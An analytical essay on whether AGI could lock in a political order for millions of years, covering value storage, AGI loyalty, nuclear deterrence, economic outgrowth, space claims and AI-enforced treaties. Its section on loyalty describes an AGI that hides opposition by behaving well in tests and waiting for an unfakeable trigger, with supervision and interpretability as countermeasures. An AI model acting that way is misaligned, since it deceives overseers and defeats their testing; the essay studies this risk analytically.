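Finnveden and colleagues define a feature of the world as locked in at a particular time if its long-run form was notably uncertain before then and far fewer possibilities have a real chance afterwards. Human extinction is an example. In global value lock-in, powerful actors could at first have ended up with many different values, but afterwards they all hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely to adopt any others. Global value lock-in can eventually end, but it has to last for millions of years to count.

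The philosopher Toby Ord had earlier described lock-in as making key aspects of a civilization almost impossible to change. Finnveden and colleagues reject this definition because it depends on whose abilities we consider. Suppose a ruler builds an AI police chief designed to keep the constitution exactly as it is. The chief could let people amend it but never will. Whether change is "possible" depends on whether we count the chief among those who have a choice. We avoid this problem if we ask only how likely the constitution is to change. The philosopher William MacAskill makes a similar point about human rulers in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for the research group Forethought. He thinks rulers who could change their minds but won't are among the most important cases.

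The probability-based definition has its own drawbacks. It treats a dictator who freezes his first idea of a good society the same as a people who have debated for centuries and are unlikely to change their minds. It also has no sharp boundary, since nobody can say exactly how much the uncertainty has to shrink for the definition to apply.

### Preserving the values

A permanent order needs a record of its values that doesn't decay. Writing has preserved values for thousands of years, but a text can't cover every question that comes up later. The Bible still influences people today, but readers have to guess what its writers would have thought of genetic engineering. The founders of a new order could discuss thousands of difficult cases with an AGI until it could predict how they would judge new ones. If scientists learned to simulate a human brain on a computer, the founders could even leave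 working copies of themselves.

Computers can protect such a record from damage by keeping several copies and comparing them. Suppose a computer stores one bit, a 0 or a 1, and each year there is a 1% chance that damage flips it. After a century, the bit has a 43% chance of being wrong. Now suppose there are three copies in different places, and once a year a program resets all three to whatever the majority shows. The record goes wrong only if at least two copies flip in the same year, which has a probability of

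3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

or about one in 3,400. With 11 copies, the chance falls to about one in 2.3 billion a year. An AGI contains a great many bits, but the number of copies needed grows slowly. With 31 copies of a trillion bits, the chance of even one uncorrected error in a million years is about three in a million. Real hardware is far more reliable than this, and engineers have cleverer codes that need much less storage.

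The calculation assumes that errors are independent. A flood could destroy every copy in a building at once, so the copies have to be far enough apart that only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could destroy them all. Finnveden and colleagues call this part of their argument solid, which seems right, since computers are already good at copying data exactly. But the method also preserves mistakes, so if the AGI misunderstood its founders, all 31 copies would misunderstand them in the same way.

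### Whether the AGI would stay loyal

Like Aschenbrenner and Amodei, Finnveden and colleagues expect that AGI could replace the people a government now has to rely on. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, think permanent loyalty would be much easier to get from AI supporters than from human ones.

AGI could make a political order permanent only if somebody solves alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its designers intend. Finnveden and colleagues admit that humanity currently knows less about controlling advanced AI than about controlling people. But they think a government that wanted permanence and already dominated the world would face an easier version of the problem than AI companies do. AI about as capable as a human would be enough, so the government wouldn't have to control a superintelligence. It could also ban competing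 AI, which would let it use slow and expensive safety methods. And the AGI's values would only have to be close to those of the government's founders, since the alternative is to hand power to successive generations of people with different values.

If nobody solves alignment before AGI spreads, Finnveden and colleagues think AI systems with unintended goals would probably end up ruling the world. That order might also be permanent, but no country races to AGI to bring it about.

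Values instilled in today's models may not last, since Perplexity changed DeepSeek's R1 with little retraining. A permanent government would need either a more durable way to instil values in its AGI or complete control over who could retrain it.

Even a loyal AGI's values might change as it learns. Suppose a constitution gives every adult a vote, and 300 years later people can make digital copies of themselves. The AGI must decide whether each copy may vote. To decide well, it has to learn about these copies, which might change its values, as new experiences do in people. Finnveden and colleagues suggest starting several fresh copies of the original AGI, giving each the facts in a different order, and comparing their answers. If the answers differ, the institution can choose a safe option, such as a ban on copying people, and keep its AGIs away from the question in future. An institution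 extremely worried about its AGIs' values changing could stop research in philosophy, or even halt all technological progress.

Testing could also miss an AGI that secretly opposed the regime, because the AGI could behave well in every test and wait for a signal that the testers couldn't fake. For example, it could plan to rebel only when it saw the two enormous prime numbers that multiply to give a particular product. Multiplying the primes is easy, but recovering them from the product can be practically impossible, so no tester would be able to show them to the AGI. Finnveden and colleagues would have other AGIs supervise it whenever such an input appeared, or read its intentions from its internal workings. They think AI could probably become transparent enough for the second approach if an institution were willing to pay for it.

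They are less certain about loyalty than about storage. They think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate drift from within, and they know of no credible objection to total stability. But they can't show that they have found every possible source of drift, and an unknown one could emerge over a million years.

### Whether anyone could bring it down

The last step of the argument starts from an institution that already has uncontested military and economic dominance over the world. Finnveden and colleagues argue that only a global disaster or an organized enemy could then end the institution, and that the institution could prevent both.

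Natural disasters seem the easier problem. Ord put the risk that one of them destroys civilization this century at about one in 10,000. If the risk stayed the same every century, humanity would have a 37% chance of surviving a million years. An AI civilization should do better, because asteroids and volcanoes threaten the whole world mainly by filling the sky with dust and killing crops. AGI wouldn't need food, and it could run on nuclear power until the sky cleared.

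To stop human enemies, the institution could assign an AGI to watch each person all the time. In 2022, renting computing power roughly equal to or greater than a human brain's cost about $10 an hour. Watching eight billion people at that price would cost about $700 trillion a year, several times what the world produces. But the price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade, and AGI could make the world much richer. Finnveden and colleagues also doubt that the institution would need to watch everyone so closely. It would mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, a rival power or an independent settlement in space. It could even let people vote to change the system.

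They also call this step solid, given dominance. They are especially confident that a civilization could stay stable on Earth for millions of years, since it could give up growth and new technology to do so. Lasting trillions of years would require space travel and some luck with physics, and might bring encounters with aliens. Aliens aside, they think a society could more likely than not remain stable for that long. They consider the arguments fairly robust support for the weaker claim that such stability has at least a 20% chance of being possible. These are probabilities that someone could build such a society, and the chance that anyone will is lower.

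### MacAskill's recipe for a permanent constitution

MacAskill describes how a hegemon, which could be a country, a company or an alliance, could use AGI to keep a constitution in force indefinitely. The hegemon trains an AGI to understand the constitution and pursue the goal of enforcing it. It then gives the AGI power, either by letting it run the country or by building every military and police robot to obey the constitution and consult the AGI when the meaning is unclear. The robots also prevent anyone from building robots with other loyalties. The hegemon stores copies of the AGI's weights in several places. As the AGIs doing the daily work learn and change, it reloads the original to check that they still have the same goal. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution instead of asking the Supreme Court.

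The founders would have to decide whether to keep a way of changing the AGI's goal. If they kept one, the constitution would last only as long as whoever next controlled that mechanism stayed loyal to it. If they didn't, they couldn't correct a mistake they noticed a year later.

MacAskill describes other technologies that could make a political order last, including ones that greatly extend life. Stalin's death in 1953 gave his successors a chance to change course. If he had been able to copy his mind onto computers, he could have filled the Politburo, the army and the police with copies of himself and ruled indefinitely, unless someone attacked from outside.

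Rulers could also design their successors and subjects. MacAskill expects most new beings to be AI systems, whose goals their makers can choose. A dictator who designed a population to support him would have no reason to spy on it. The same technology could stop a society from changing even without a dictator. If moral views improve partly because children disagree with their parents, well-meaning parents who could choose their children's values might end that progress.

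Finally, people might learn to modify their own minds. A religious believer could remove their capacity to doubt, and a party member could make their loyalty irreversible to prove its depth. This would matter most if those people held power for centuries.

A country might not need to dominate the world to use these methods at home, and MacAskill thinks two countries could bind themselves with a treaty that AGI enforces. But global value lock-in requires that no powerful actor adopts other values, which is much easier to guarantee when there is only one powerful actor.

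### Extending a short hold on power

A state that lasts a million years could be built in stages. MacAskill imagines leaders of a world government who can ensure they stay in power for 10 years. They use those years to secure another 20, and those 20 to secure another 40. He calls the point where this process can continue indefinitely "lock-in escape velocity". Finnveden and colleagues describe a similar process and add that the leaders could start before they had all the technology or knew exactly which values they wanted to keep.

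Whether this works depends on how quickly the risk of losing power shrinks. Ten such periods, each twice as long as the last, would add up to a little over 10,000 years. A regime with a 10% chance of losing power in each period would have only a 35% chance of surviving all ten, and would almost certainly fall eventually. But if the risk halved every time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the regime would have about an 81% chance of never falling. Each time leaders renew their hold on power, they therefore have to become much safer than they were before, even though each period is longer.

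MacAskill thinks that steps taken long before a political order can technically be made permanent could still matter. He suggests that the American founders may prove to have shaped the far future. Their constitution has preserved some liberal values for more than two centuries, and if the United States won the race to superintelligence and built AGI-enforced institutions on them, those values could last far longer. This is close to the most ambitious political case for racing.

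MacAskill estimates that events this century will reduce the variance in the value of the future by about a third. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread, so he expects someone in 2100 to face a narrower range of good and bad futures than we do. A third of the variance could disappear because there is a one-in-three chance that some event settles the future completely, or because events are certain to settle it partly, so the estimate doesn't imply a one-in-three chance of lock-in. He attributes most of the reduction to causes other than human extinction or AI taking over. The figure is his personal judgment, and a reader who doubts that a hegemon will arise would have reason to choose a lower one.

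### Why governments have fallen so far

Many rulers have wanted their regimes to last, and there is good historical evidence about what stopped them. Finnveden and colleagues discuss four causes of change and how AGI might remove each.

| Cause | Past example | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign intervention | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lost a war and ended after 12 years | A world government, or no rival able to intervene |
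| Ageing and death | New leaders in the Soviet Union and China changed their parties' ideology | Longer lives, or an AGI that rules in the leader's place |
| New technology | Printing helped Protestantism to spread | An end to invention, or a lead too large for any invention to overturn |
| Rebellion | An army joins a coup or refuses to stop it | AI soldiers and police that stay loyal |

The causes don't matter equally. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But Anders Sandberg, a researcher on the long-term future, calculated that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. Both could be right, since most dictators lose power before old age kills them, but one who dies in office may leave a successor with very different ideas. *Power laws in the Roman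 Empire* cites a count in which 43 of 69 Roman emperors died violently, by murder, by suicide or in battle, so loyal AI soldiers would have helped most emperors more than a cure for aging.

Foreign countries can also destabilize a regime without invading it. According to Caplan, Soviet party members lost faith in their system partly because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A loyal robot army wouldn't solve that problem unless it also kept out news from abroad, or unless the human party members no longer mattered.

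Only half of national constitutions last more than 19 years, according to *The Endurance of National Constitutions* by Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton. If the risk of replacement never changed, a constitution would have less than one chance in a thousand trillion of lasting a thousand years. Constitutions in Western Europe and North America have lasted longer. Brian Christopher Jones, a law lecturer at the University of Liverpool, counted 95 there that lasted 43 years on average, and those still in force have an average age of 105. Good design can improve a constitution's chances, but in *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (2007), Elkins and colleagues identify ambitious leaders as a principal threat. An AGI would remove that threat if it enforced the constitution even against the president, but would make it worse if it obeyed the president instead.

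Constitutions are an imperfect measure of lasting values. A country can replace its constitution and remain a democracy, or keep the same one while its values change greatly. The US Constitution protected slavery for decades before an amendment abolished it.

Data on whole states test the idea of escape velocity more directly, since a regime can last forever only if its risk of ending shrinks towards zero. Scheffer, van Nes, Kemp and colleagues (2023), in *The vulnerability of aging states*, found that this risk rose over the first 200 years of pre-modern states and then levelled off. Their data covered 324 states over five millennia, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*, and a few states survived for thousands of years. *Cliophysics* found several patterns among modern political systems. In some countries the risk was high at first, then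 steady, and then rose again with age, while in others it fell steadily. A steady fall would lead to escape velocity only if it continued towards zero.

All these governments were made up of mortal people and had no AGI, so the data can't rule out lock-in. Advocates of the idea explain why lock-in could happen, but the data show that it would be unprecedented.

### Whether a permanent state would rot

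The economist Robin Hanson thinks MacAskill is too quick to infer stable values from immortality. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), he points out that companies, cities and nations don't die of old age either, yet their values change a great deal. Computer programs can also live forever, but in practice they decay. Immortality doesn't let anyone take over the world, either. Until recently, biologists thought that individual bacteria were immortal, yet bacteria compete fiercely. Hanson therefore argues that MacAskill's argument works only if one AI system, or whoever controls it, races far ahead of everyone else in a very short time, which Hanson has long doubted will happen.

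In *Will World Government Rot?*, Hanson explains the decay by comparing it to what happens to software. Programmers keep adding features and adjusting the software to new machines and customers. Parts that used to be separate come to depend on each other, so each change is harder than the last, until it is easier to start again. He sees the same pattern in legal systems, old companies and empires. Industries with many competing firms keep improving because better firms can replace those that have decayed, but a world government would have no competitor to replace it.

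Finnveden and colleagues partly answer this by pointing out that exact copies don't wear out and that an institution can reset its AGIs to their original state as often as it likes. The decay Hanson describes comes mostly from changing a system to suit a changing world, so a government that stopped the world from changing could avoid much of that decay. But it would have to give up growth and discovery, which few rulers would want, and it could do so safely only if no rival was still improving. A government that kept adapting would remain vulnerable to both rot and drift.

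Hanson has since conceded part of the argument. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, he writes that a world government that worked like any existing government probably wouldn't last long, but that a far more competent one might. He has in mind futarchy, his proposal for a government in which voters choose goals and betting markets predict which policies would achieve them. A futarchy with the goal of preserving itself could be good at preventing rivals from emerging. AGI could presumably make a government more competent too, so his doubts apply less once AGI exists.

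### Competition as the hardest cause to remove

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, believes AI could lead to lock-in but calls this one of the weakest points in his argument about the coming century. In *Weak point in “most important century”* (2021), he writes that technology could remove most sources of change, including death, new generations, natural disasters and a government's limited knowledge of what its people are doing. People might also lose the wish to improve society once there was little left to improve.

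Karnofsky is much less sure that competition between societies would end. A government with perfect control at home can still face an attack from abroad, and better technology helps the attacker as well as the defender. Hanson had raised this objection, and Karnofsky replies with three ways competition might end. The first country to automate scientific research could gain the equivalent of centuries of progress from a lead of a few months. The great powers could agree to divide up space and leave each other alone. Or settlements in space could turn out to be much easier to defend than to attack.

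If competition continued, the future might still be partly predictable. Karnofsky suggests that the hardest-working and most aggressive beings could crowd out the rest, whatever anyone had wanted. Assadi points out in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that competition has already driven people into a change nobody chose, the rise of agriculture. He thinks only a world government, strong cooperation between countries or a strong advantage for defenders could stop such changes. A country that tried to freeze its values while competing with others might have to abandon them to keep up.

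The philosopher Eric Schliesser raises a more political objection in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022). Finnveden and colleagues assume that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up the institution, and Schliesser considers it utopian to expect something so close to world peace. He also accuses MacAskill of treating technology as the cause of uniform values and ignoring the institutions that keep values diverse. Writing, for example, was supposed to make ideas permanent, but it also produced a great many new ones.

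Finnveden and colleagues claim only that such an institution is possible, so they could be right even if governments are unlikely to agree to one. MacAskill's version doesn't need an agreement, because he expects rapid AI progress to turn a small lead into dominance. But Schliesser's objection is strongest if nuclear deterrents survive, because then no country could dominate the others by force, and a world government would need the consent of rivals with strong reasons to refuse.

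### Who would want permanence

A government that could lock in its values might choose not to. Finnveden and colleagues concede that perhaps almost nobody would choose to build an institution whose goal they could never change. The decision would be especially awkward in a democracy, because a government that may lose the next election would have to deny every later government a choice of values. It could instead make only the voting system permanent and leave everything else open.

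People also have strong motives to make a political order permanent. MacAskill lists rulers who tried to wipe out rival beliefs, from the pope who launched a crusade against the Cathars in 1209 to Pol Pot. A ruler who has secured power for ten years will usually want ten more, since power helps with almost any goal. Even people with no grand ambitions may fear that fascists will take over if they don't act first. AGI could add a more immediate motive by speeding up inventions, crises and shifts in power. Leaders who only wanted to survive the next few decades might build surveillance and enforcement systems that their successors could easily extend.

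Somebody is also more likely to try as time passes. A 0.1% chance each year of a successful lock-in would add up to a 63% chance over a thousand years. Karnofsky notes that an open society can become closed at any time and might then never reopen. The calculation fails if open societies learn to protect themselves and the annual risk falls towards zero. But Finnveden and colleagues observe that a society that had permanently ruled out lock-in would have made at least that feature of itself stable.

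Being first to AGI would not give a country a motive to make its political order permanent, or at first the means to do so. Finnveden and colleagues say that, once AGI exists, it could take additional time to develop AI stable enough to make permanent institutions feasible. During that time, the leading country would have to solve alignment thoroughly enough to trust an AGI with its army, while its rivals built AGI of their own. A lead of 12 to 24 months may not be long enough, and a country that had raced to AGI would probably have postponed much of the slow safety work that lock-in requires.

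## What a leader can achieve while rivals keep their nuclear deterrent

A government that used AGI to make its rule permanent would still have to stop other countries from overturning it. If it couldn't disarm its nuclear-armed rivals, it would need some way other than conquest to turn its lead into lasting influence.

### Why nuclear deterrence would probably survive

In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that deterrence would survive AGI. To escape a rival's deterrent, a country would have to destroy nearly all of the rival's nuclear weapons before they could be used, or stop nearly all of them from reaching their targets. Fearon doubts that AGI would make either reliable.

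A disarming attack would have to hit every submarine, bomber and missile truck at about the same moment. Thousands of sensors, computers and missiles would have to work together on the first attempt, because nobody can rehearse such an attack on the real target. AGI could simulate it, but the attacker couldn't check whether the simulation was right. The defender could also add decoys or move its weapons at random. A missile shield wouldn't stop bombs delivered by other means. A country could smuggle one in with other cargo or release it from an underwater drone near a port.

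Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who write about AI and nuclear strategy, make a similar case in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice. They point out that a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker who missed one submarine would probably not achieve a meaningful victory.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) puts the attacker's choice into a formula. Let π be the chance that a first strike succeeds, V the value of victory, D the cost of the nuclear war that follows a failure, and I the cost of preparing. Attacking pays only if

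πV > (1 − π)D + I

If an attempt at victory has a 90% chance of success and otherwise ends in nuclear war, the benefit of victory must be more than a ninth of the harm of the war to justify the attempt, even leaving out the cost of preparing. The paper argues that this calculation doesn't apply to a race to AGI, but only because it assumes that the winner dominates the loser in every field and that the loser has no credible second strike. If the loser keeps its missiles, the calculation must again include the harm of nuclear war.

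Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, gives the best reason to doubt Fearon. He thinks deterrents have survived because defeating them is too expensive, and that AI could change this. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender runs out of money first. Pimpale expects that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper for the leading country while its rivals' costs stay the same. But in his example the interceptor's cost falls to $100,000, which is a hundredfold drop. A tenfold drop would only make the interceptor as expensive as the missile.

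Winter-Levy and Lalwani also accept that a rival could be vulnerable for a while if AI improved faster than governments could adapt. Fearon's view still seems more likely for a lead of a year or two, because the attacker would need to be nearly certain of success, and a few surviving weapons would be enough for the defender.

North Korea shows how much protection a small nuclear arsenal gives. It has 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, yet the United States can't safely invade it and has failed to make it give up its weapons. Fearon compares conflicts before the nuclear age to wrestling matches, which depended on size, strength and skill. Conflicts between nuclear powers are more like auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more can outbid a much stronger opponent, and a government usually cares more about its own survival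 than any foreign power cares about removing it.

Nuclear deterrence protects only what a country cares about enough to risk nuclear war. Fearon thinks AGI could help a leader seize marginal territory from a nuclear power, and it could help much more against a country with neither nuclear weapons nor an ally that has them.

### What the winner does next

In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, the writer Gwern Branwen asks advocates of racing what they would do after winning. He supposes that the United States reaches AGI a year or two before China. China then realizes its mistake, declares an emergency and rushes to build its own AGI, which is easier the second time because everyone now knows that AGI is possible and knows a good deal about how to build it.

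Gwern suggests that the United States could hack China's AI programmes, ask the United Nations to ban rival AGIs and approve air strikes, placate China by sharing the technology, or do nothing and enjoy a year of economic growth above 10% before the Chinese systems arrive. He doesn't accept "ask the AGI" as an answer, because the AGI may only suggest plans that people have already refused to carry out.

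Air strikes on a nuclear power would be extremely dangerous. Hacking is more plausible, because some sabotage would be too limited or too hard to trace to provoke a nuclear response. In another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the strategist Karl Mueller thinks there must be some threshold below which an attacker is fairly safe, but that neither side can be sure beforehand where it is. Sabotage would also only delay China, so the United States would have to keep sabotaging every serious Chinese project for as long as it wanted to maintain its monopoly, with the same risk of escalation each time.

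Advocates of racing could give Gwern four better answers. The leader could make its political order permanent at home, outgrow everyone else economically, claim the resources of space, or negotiate a treaty that AI enforces.

### A permanent order at home

MacAskill thinks a country could use AGI to lock in its own constitution indefinitely, even without ruling the world, if it held a stable share of global power.

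Such a country would be safest under defence dominance, when holding territory or resources is much easier than seizing them. Castles and trenches favoured defenders until attackers found ways to overcome them. MacAskill suggests that advanced technology could make the defenders' advantage permanent. Fearon guesses that AGI would favour defenders in ordinary warfare too, because attackers have to cross open ground and AGI would improve the weapons aimed at them.

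A country with nuclear weapons may be unable to hold its border, but it can deter an invasion by threatening devastating retaliation. Either a defensible border or nuclear deterrence could protect several permanent political orders side by side, such as an American one based on the Constitution and a Chinese one based on Party rule.

Reaching AGI first would matter little to a country that wants only to preserve its own system. China could reach AGI two years after the United States and still use it to make the Party's rule permanent. It would need only a nuclear deterrent that survived those two years and alignment good enough to trust an AGI with its police and army. The United States could also make its own system permanent if it came second. Such a country therefore has more reason to get alignment right than to get AGI early.

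A permanent order that relied on nuclear weapons would have to keep them effective. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that a cautious institution might halt research to stop its AGI's values from drifting. This would be risky for a government with nuclear rivals, because if they went on improving their sensors and interceptors, its deterrent might stop working after a few decades. Winter-Levy and Lalwani note that a country often doesn't need the newest technology to keep its weapons safe. The government could perhaps freeze most of its society and keep a small, modern defence programme, but that programme would be a source of change that the founders couldn't fully control.

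A rival's nuclear threat would be very unlikely to prevent lock-in within the leader's own country. Suppose Beijing threatened nuclear war unless Washington dismantled an AGI that enforced the Constitution. Americans would care far more about the outcome than the Chinese government would, and everyone would know it. The rival might also have no obvious moment to make its threat, since a government could introduce loyal police robots one city at a time.

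Foreign propaganda would be harder to keep out. Fearon expects AGI to make it more effective, mainly by spreading distrust, but he thinks it fanciful that anyone could use AGI to persuade a whole population of a single view. A foreign power could therefore weaken an open society more easily than it could convert one. This probably favours autocracies, which can block foreign media and don't need their citizens to trust each other.

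### Outgrowing the rest of the world

The leader might also gain power by getting rich. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson of Forethought describes how a country could come to produce nearly all the world's output without attacking anyone. He calls the argument speculative.

Today countries of different sizes can grow at the same rate, which keeps their shares of world output the same. AGI could change this because an economy could spend its output on computers and robots that do the work of people, then use the extra output to buy more of them. Growth would speed up as an economy got larger, so the larger economy would grow faster and its share of world output would rise. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to accelerate growth this much.

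He illustrates the idea with the formula

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is a country's output at the start, Y(t) is its output after t years, and k sets how strongly size speeds up growth. The growth rate is k times current output, so an economy twice as large grows at twice the rate. Suppose k is 0.0005 a year and two economies start at 60 and 40, with no trade or exchange of technology between them. The larger grows by 3% a year at first and the smaller by 2%.

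| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 86 | 50 | 63% |
| 20 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 30 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 33 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

Four months after year 33, the formula gives the larger economy infinite output, so it can't describe a real economy for that long. Growth would slow as the leader ran short of energy, materials or new inventions, and the smaller economy could then catch up. In this example, the smaller economy would pass 6,000 shortly before year 50, about 17 years after the larger one. Even if the rival copied nothing, faster growth alone wouldn't make the leader's dominance permanent. The leader would have to use those years to do something its rival couldn't undo.

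One objection Davidson considers is that countries trade, so the relevant size is that of the whole trading group. The United States produces about 25% of world output. If the countries producing the other 75% traded freely among themselves, they would outgrow it. The leader therefore needs more than half of world output, either alone or with allies.

Davidson thinks the United States could produce most of the world's output alone. Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take the American share to about 70%. (The current American share of 25% can't grow eightfold, but it would reach 73% if the ratio of American output to everyone else's rose eightfold.) He adds that the United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

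Another objection is that no country makes everything it needs. Makers of advanced chips, for example, depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML. Davidson isn't persuaded. He imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut output everywhere to a third of its previous level. The leader would still have more than half of the world's remaining output, and if its economy was doubling every year, it would soon recover. It could also separate gradually, or threaten to leave in order to get better terms. But Davidson may underrate the politics. A two-thirds fall in output would be more than twice as deep as America's in the Great Depression, and an elected government would have to promise voters that the suffering would be brief.

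The strongest objection is technological diffusion, the spread of a technology from its inventor to others by sale, copying, publication or theft. Rivals can copy what the leader has to invent. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades, partly by adopting existing technology. Davidson recalls that OpenAI made its o1 reasoning model much easier to reproduce just by announcing it with a graph of its performance. Rivals can also train on the outputs of any model a company sells access to, and take apart any robot they buy. If technology spread instantly and completely, the two economies in the table would grow at the same rate and keep their 60% and 40% shares.

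Diffusion could be hard to stop even if nobody stole the technology. An American AGI would be worth most when combined with factories, raw materials and human workers, and most of those are outside the United States. American companies would compete to sell its services to a German manufacturer, for instance, and the AGI would show German workers how to build better robots. Those robots would then build the next generation in Germany. Washington could forbid such sales, but the United States would lose a great deal of revenue and might lose customers to Chinese companies.

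Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop diffusion, and he doesn't know whether any country would make one. Excluding other democracies would offend many Americans and make them poorer. He thinks the most likely version is an alliance that extends today's chip controls to outgrow authoritarian countries. Its members would have to trust each other, because some of them could later outgrow the rest, just as 51 people out of 100 could leave the other 49 behind and then 26 of the 51 could leave behind the other 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology might hold the alliance together.

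Economic dominance wouldn't by itself give the leader control over a nuclear rival. Winter-Levy and Lalwani point out that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States has little leverage over what Russia cares about most. They add that the United States lost wars in Vietnam and Afghanistan despite having far better technology than its opponents. The comparison with Russia is weaker evidence at the end of the table, where the leader's economy is 51 times as large as its rival's. A country that rich might be able to afford all the satellites and interceptors in Pimpale's plan. It is therefore hard to assume both that the leader becomes this dominant and that its rivals' deterrents survive, and a rival would have good reason to act before the gap grew that large.

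But it isn't clear when the rival would act. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless, and growing at 3% instead of 2% looks harmless. In the table, the leader's share rises by only nine percentage points in the first 20 years. The gain in any single year would be too small to justify risking a nuclear war, so the rival's threat to start one would not be credible.

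The last few years would be different, because the leader's output grows tenfold between year 30 and year 33. Rendall and colleagues think a government might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, to stop a rival from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, especially if the rival's AI was visibly improving itself rapidly. A threat would be more credible by then, though it might also come too late. Mueller lists many smaller steps a worried rival could take first, including cyberattacks, sabotage of power supplies and the assassination of researchers. To avoid such attacks, the leader might have to share some of its gains, which would make it less dominant.

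### First claims in space

Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. Davidson argues that a country with a temporary lead could take control of the solar system's energy and materials, which would leave it with more than 99.9% of all resources.

How much of the solar system a leading country could claim depends on whether arriving first gives it a large advantage. Without one, a country with 60% of world output might be able to launch only 60% of the equipment and claim 60% of the resources. Its share would be no larger than before, but it could last much longer. If a country temporarily reached 90% of world output, its rivals on Earth would catch up once it had nothing left to invent, so the growth argument alone doesn't explain how its lead could become permanent. But if it had claimed 90% of the solar system in the meantime, they might never catch up.

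MacAskill applies the same reasoning to other stars. He estimates that the sun's total output over a few minutes or hours could send small spacecraft, at close to the speed of light, to every star system in the galaxy and to other galaxies. Each could carry an AGI and tiny robots to build an industry on arrival. If a star system is much easier to defend than to attack, its first owners could keep it indefinitely. How the stars were divided would then help decide who held power for a very long time. A rule of first come, first served would favour whoever was strongest when settlement began, and an auction would favour whoever was richest.

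These claims depend on an industry in space that nobody is close to building. A lead of 12 to 24 months would be enough only if AGI made growth extraordinarily fast. Otherwise China would have its own AGI and spacecraft long before the United States could occupy much of the solar system. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 also forbids countries to claim territory in space, though a country powerful enough to take the solar system might ignore it.

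A rival could resist the leader's expansion into space more credibly than its economic growth. Nobody would believe a threat to destroy Los Angeles over a solar collector near Mercury, but a threat to destroy the collector itself would be believable because nobody lives there. Launch sites and satellites are also vulnerable. The rival would have to act early, however, because it couldn't stop a spacecraft travelling at nearly the speed of light, and nuclear weapons aimed at American cities would deter the United States less once many Americans and most of their industry were in space.

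The rival might also decide that the fight wasn't worth it. With only 1% of the sun's energy, it would have at least ten million times as much as now reaches the whole Earth. It would worry more about what a neighbour with the other 99% might do later. Davidson suggests that the leader could promise to respect other countries' sovereignty. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could make such a promise believable. It concludes that this would be difficult if rivals were confident that America was about to gain a decisive strategic advantage and would use it against them. If they were unsure, which the paper considers more realistic, reassurance might be enough to keep them from attacking first.

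### Treaties that AI enforces

The leader could break a promise once it became stronger. *Freeing Thucydides* describes this problem as a common cause of war. A rising power and a declining one would usually both prefer some settlement to fighting, but the rising power can't guarantee that it will honor the settlement later. The declining power may therefore fight while it still has a chance.

Within a country, courts and police make people keep their contracts. Rival great powers have never had an enforcer they both trusted, and the essay suggests that AI could become one. The two countries would agree on rules, and their AI systems would jointly train a new system to enforce them. Both sides could inspect its weights and hold them in joint custody. MacAskill adds that each country must be able to verify that all the other's military and police AI follows the treaty, which is a demanding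 condition. A president's own robots would then refuse to carry out an attack that the treaty banned.

Nobody can do this yet. Inspecting a model's weights doesn't reveal how it will behave, and one side could sabotage the joint system during training without the other noticing. Any tool that checks for sabotage needs checking too. *Freeing Thucydides* replies that the two sides need only enough confidence to prefer the treaty to the alternative, and that anything on a large scale is hard to hide. That seems right for robot armies and data centres, but less so for a set of weights, which fits on a few disks.

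Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in a third chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, identify a problem that better technology may not solve. Civilian and military AI are so similar and so intermixed that inspectors could not tell them apart without seeing many of a country's economic and military secrets. A government might refuse such inspections even if it intended to keep its promises.

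A less ambitious treaty could work without an AI enforcer. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the size of training runs and verify the limits by tracking AI chips. Such a treaty would stop the race instead of settling what the winner gets, but it too would require both governments to agree.

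A rival can block a treaty just by refusing to sign it, as the Soviet Union did with the American plan for atomic energy in 1946. A nuclear deterrent also lets the rival demand better terms, since it will reject anything worse than keeping its weapons and its independence. The leader can refuse too, and Pimpale argues that it has no reason to join a treaty that benefits only the weaker side. He probably overstates this, because the leader would also gain from avoiding sabotage, an expensive arms race and a possible nuclear war.

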